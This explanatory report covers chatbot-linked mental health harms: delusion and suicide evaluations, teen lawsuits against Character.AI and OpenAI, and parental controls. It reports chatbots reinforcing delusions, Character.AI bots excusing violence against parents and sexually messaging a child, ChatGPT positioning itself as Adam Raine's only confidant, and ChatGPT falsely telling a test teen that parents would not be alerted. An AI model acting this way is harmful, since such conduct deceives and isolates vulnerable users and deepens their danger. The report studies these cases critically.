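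So the 560,000 figure could be much too high or much too low. It also doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made ill, because some of them would have been psychotic or manic without it, and OpenAI published no comparison with people who don't use chatbots. Elon University's survey is even less specific, since the 15% of companion users who said chatbots made them feel less in touch with reality could have meant very different things.

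Researchers in Denmark searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, according to PsyPost. Mentions rose clearly over time. Some of that increase must come from chatbots becoming popular and from clinicians learning to ask about them. The search would also miss patients whose doctors never asked.

### What the companies changed

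By the time the explainer was published, OpenAI had added reminders to take a break during long sessions and hired a psychiatrist to work on safety research. Anthropic had revised its guidelines for Claude so that the chatbot would identify problematic interactions earlier and avoid reinforcing dangerous patterns. Anthropic's change seems more promising than break reminders because it addresses what the chatbot writes rather than how long the conversation lasts, and someone who believes he is about to save the world can easily dismiss a reminder.

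In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. On over 1,000 mental health conversations, its automated grader judged 92% of the new version's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the GPT-5 of mid-August. The earlier score is surprisingly low for a model OpenAI had presented as less flattering, although the company had deliberately chosen difficult conversations. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies, a more modest improvement. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the company's mental health tests, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion.

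Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, released the broadest outside test on August 31, 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and ran more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models that came out between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviors, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike.

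The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These rates come from a set of hard cases, so they don't show how often real users with delusions get a bad answer. Transluce could test the older models only through the APIs that software developers use, without whatever safeguards their consumer apps once had.

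A reply can also be both helpful and harmful. Axios's *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reported that models increasingly urge people to seek support but still supply what they ask for, including stories that feed delusional thinking. Counting how often a chatbot displays a hotline number would not detect the harmful content. OpenAI told Axios that the results showed "encouraging progress", and Google and Anthropic also said they were working on improvements.

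Other tests agree less about long conversations, where spirals happen.

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), human raters scored five models with and without a long history of delusional talk. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more cautious. Some of the safer replies acknowledged earlier mistakes and used the rapport with the user to change course.

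Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with DelusionEval, a test that uses real transcripts. They gave models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported harm, and examined how each model continued them. Harmful replies were substantially more common with longer histories, and newer or larger models were not consistently better. Real transcripts show the messy, half-plausible ways people talk themselves into things, which a simulated user may not reproduce. But an earlier chatbot had already led these people astray, so the test is more informative about whether a model can help someone out of a spiral than about whether it can prevent one.

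All of these results can go out of date without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, tested the same API twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behavior had completely reversed.

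## Harm to teenagers: the lawsuits and the safeguards that followed

In July 2025 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. A third of the companion users had discussed a serious matter with a chatbot instead of a person. Michael Robb, the group's head researcher, said in The Washington Post's *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn't know why* (December 2025) that most young people still spend far more time with real friends. The lawsuits concern a much smaller number of teenagers, some of whom told a chatbot things that nobody else knew.

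### Three Character.AI cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent hours talking to a Character.AI chatbot based on a "Game of Thrones" character before he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Hers was the first in a series of suits by parents, who all claimed that the app was a dangerously designed product.

J.F., the autistic 17-year-old in Texas, survived, and his case is about incitement. According to *An AI companion suggested he kill his parents* (2024), he complained to Character.AI chatbots that his parents limited his screen time. One replied that "they didn't deserve to have kids", and another presented violence against them as understandable. His mother found that the dates of the chats matched changes in his behavior, including a falling-out with his younger brother after a chatbot claimed that his parents loved his siblings more.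 The matching dates are better evidence than a general impression that he had changed, but trouble at home could explain both the chats and the behavior.

R, whom the Post identified only by an initial, was 11 when she began using the app in June 2024. She started with messages such as "I'm bored", and within about two months some characters were sending her sexual and threatening messages. Her mother thought an adult predator had written them and contacted the police. Her mother said investigators told her that "the law has not caught up to this" and that they could do nothing without a real person on the other end. The app had labeled some replies as violations of its guidelines, so the company's software had detected at least part of the material.

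### Juliana Peralta

The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) draws on 300 pages of conversations between Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, and a Character.AI chatbot called Hero. Juliana downloaded the app in August 2023 without her parents' knowledge.

Juliana told Hero, a chatbot modeled on a video game character, that she felt left out by her friends. It replied that she was a good friend and didn't deserve to be ignored. It suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt, and when her mother booked an appointment with a therapist, it advised her to go. Juliana died by suicide that November, about a week before the appointment.

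Much of this was kind, and some of it was good advice. But Hero's tone stayed optimistic as her messages became darker. When she wrote plainly about suicide, it asked her to stop and told her, "We have to work through this together, you and I." Her parents allege that it never pointed her to crisis resources. Consistent with that claim, Character.AI confirmed to the Post that it first added a crisis pop-up around October 2024, eleven months after her death.

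Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, said her daughter had needed immediate hospitalization, not a pep talk. Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the Post that the right support at a critical moment can help someone survive, and that a chatbot could in principle provide it. She thought that in the cases that had drawn public attention, the software's responses seemed to put the special relationship ahead of keeping the person alive.

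### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, had started using ChatGPT regularly for homework the previous September. The Post traced his later use in an analysis published on December 27, 2025, using account data that his family's lawyers supplied. His use rose from about an hour a day in January to five hours in March, according to a summary of the analysis in *Chatbots under lens*. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) reports that ChatGPT issued 74 warnings against suicide and referred 243 times to one method. In the final weeks, it used such language up to 20 times as often as Adam did.

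Those counts are easy to misread. ChatGPT usually writes far more than its users (it answered one short message from Adam with 384 words), so it would probably have used most words more often than he did. A warning about suicide also mentions suicide, so the counts don't distinguish replies that discouraged Adam from replies that gave him dangerous information. They do show that the software responded to signs of danger dozens of times and that the conversations continued.

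Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quoted transcripts and court records in which Adam called ChatGPT his only friend. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", and said that it had seen everything and was "still your friend". Another time, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT advised against it and offered their conversation as "the first place where someone actually sees you".

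The family's counts are separate from the Post's. Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. The complaint puts Adam's use in March at about four hours a day, not five. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. That total may exceed the Post's 74 because it includes suggestions to talk to someone he trusted. OpenAI calls the family's excerpts selective and has given the court the full transcripts under seal.

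### The product liability argument

Investigators told R's mother that they had no one to charge. Families have instead relied largely on product liability, which holds companies responsible for harm caused by defective or unreasonably dangerous products. Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center represents many of them, told the Post that the doctrine is meant to put the cost of safety on the party that can best afford it.

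To win, the families must show that a chatbot's words are the company's product, that its design foreseeably makes users dependent, that this dependence contributed to the harm, and that a safer design was available. The companies have a counterargument to each point.

Character.AI points out that users create almost all of its characters. This is a weak defense if the company means that it did not make the replies, because users choose a character's name and personality but the company's model generates what the character writes. The families argue that this makes the output the company's creation. In Garcia's case, Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected chatbot output as speech. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* recounts that the judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed. Garcia still had to prove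 those claims.

The families also sued Google, which says that it and Character.AI are "completely separate, unrelated companies" and that it never had a role in designing or managing the app's technology. The families cite a $2.7 billion deal in 2024, in which Google licensed the technology and rehired Character.AI's founders, and internal Google research that had warned of chatbots misleading people. The companies announced the deal nine months after Juliana died, so it could not have contributed to her death. Her parents' claim against Google needed evidence of what the company did or knew before she died.

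The case that dependence was foreseeable is stronger. OpenAI warned in its 2024 report on GPT-4o, the model Adam used, that users might form social relationships with it and need less human contact. Character.AI sent R emails with the subject line "Jump back in". In court, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, arguing that its terms require minors to have a parent's permission and prohibit using it for self-harm. But OpenAI evidently foresaw these uses, since it wrote rules against them.

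Causation is harder for the families to prove. OpenAI argues that Adam showed risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT. Juliana already felt isolated when she began confiding in Hero, and J.F. had social and emotional difficulties. R improved after her parents found the chats, but they also arranged therapy and watched her closely, so her recovery doesn't show what effect the chatbot had. An earlier illness doesn't by itself defeat a claim, because American courts generally require a product to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only one.

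Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had for years shown helpline numbers to people who searched for or tried to post about suicide, so a crisis message was an established precaution when Juliana downloaded Character.AI. Adam, by contrast, received many warnings. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation doesn't interrupt the harm. Two days before the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported on the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that some safeguards might fail in longer conversations.

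A stricter design would end the conversation or bring in a human. That could help someone like Adam, but it could also cut off a person who has nobody else to talk to, or discourage people from mentioning suicidal thoughts.

Garcia sued for both negligence and strict liability, under which a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern, who objects that strict liability compensates people for visible harm but discourages companies from releasing AI systems that do more good than harm overall. This is a serious worry about products that help many people in ways courts don't see, but it has less force against a negligence claim, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

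### A settlement, a bankruptcy and more suits

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and others in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Florida court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The families avoided a trial by settling, but no jury would decide whether the product liability argument was right.

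Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) noted the families' lawsuits, and Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) also pointed to the company's trouble earning revenue.

On November 16, Smirks and Pangs signed a $10 million deal to buy Character.ai. The sale depends on a court order that would transfer users' chats without their further consent, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). Because the app has so many young users, those chats are likely to include some very private conversations. Bankruptcy also generally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves claimants competing with other creditors, which could affect families who had not settled. R's mother had not yet sued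 when the Post told her story in December 2025, though her lawyers said they intended to.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints against OpenAI from two days in October 2026: eight by state attorneys general, four by private plaintiffs in San Francisco, and a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group behind the San Francisco suits, says one of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old. California courts had already combined many of the group's earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding, and Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

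The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about its products, particularly to parents. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users and made them dependent. The states may have an easier task than the families, because a government can usually prove that a company misled consumers without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. None of the cases involving teenagers appears to have reached a verdict, so the early decision in Garcia's suit is still the most informative ruling on the families' argument.

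### Age limits and parental controls

Character.AI raised its app's age rating from 12+ to 17+ in July 2024, before any of these suits. It announced the crisis pop-up one day after Garcia sued, roughly two years after the app's launch. Parental controls followed in March 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

On November 24, 2025, Character.AI began removing under-18s' ability to chat with its characters. Deniz Demir, its head of safety engineering, called this "an extraordinary step". It was the most drastic of the safeguards and didn't depend on a chatbot handling a crisis well, but the company still had to identify minors, which it tried to do from users' account information and activity.

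OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers but gave parents some control. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025), published on September 29, a month after the Raines sued, describes how a parent and a teenager can link their accounts. The teenager's account then automatically gets stricter limits on graphic content and on sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or turn off its voice, memory and image features.

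If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. Parents can't read the chats. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) connects this limit to the company's wish to balance safety with teenagers' privacy. OpenAI admitted that the guardrails were "not foolproof" and that some alerts would be false alarms, but considered this better than not alerting parents.

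Parental controls help only if a parent knows about the chatbot and the teenager agrees to link accounts. Juliana's parents didn't know she used Character.AI, and R's mother had never heard of it. OpenAI therefore also began introducing a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies the teenage settings automatically.

In July 2026 the company extended its parent alerts to cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The following month it combined its protections and some new features in ChatGPT for Teens, a version for ages 13 to 17 (Malwarebytes, *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, 2026).

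### Tests of ChatGPT's controls

Early reviewers found that the controls did not always work. Boyle, writing for the website Movieguide, reported that ChatGPT sometimes made images after a parent had turned that feature off. It also still discussed self-harm and eating disorders, although it had begun to offer professional resources. Alerts did not always reach parents, and some took up to 24 hours, which could make them useless in an emergency.

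Experts told Consumer Reports that teenagers could get around the controls fairly easily, and one objected to making parents manage the risks of a product that the company could make safer. *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, Zhu's study for the Family Online Safety Institute, used a simulated teenager's account and found that some safeguards worked as intended, but it also found gaps in age checks, slow enforcement and exposure to risky content.

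The 2026 tests of the alerts produced conflicting results. For *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, Nelson (2026) posed as a 13-year-old for several weeks and sent explicit statements about suicide, but the linked parent account received no alert. In June, AirDroid ran a similar test and received alerts within two minutes. OpenAI may have fixed the system between the tests, or its reviewers may have judged the two sets of messages differently.

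Both tests come from companies that sell competing monitoring products and so have a reason to find fault with OpenAI's free controls. AirDroid's favorable result is somewhat more believable because it goes against that interest. But neither test can show how often the system misses a real teenager in danger. Transluce's finding that the newest models almost never endorse or facilitate suicide is more encouraging, though it concerns the models' replies rather than the alerts.

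Nelson also found a problem that faster alerts would not solve. When the supposed teenager asked whether ChatGPT would tell their parents, it replied that nobody would contact them, even though OpenAI had designed the system to contact parents in an emergency. A teenager who learned this only after an alert might be less willing to ask for help again.
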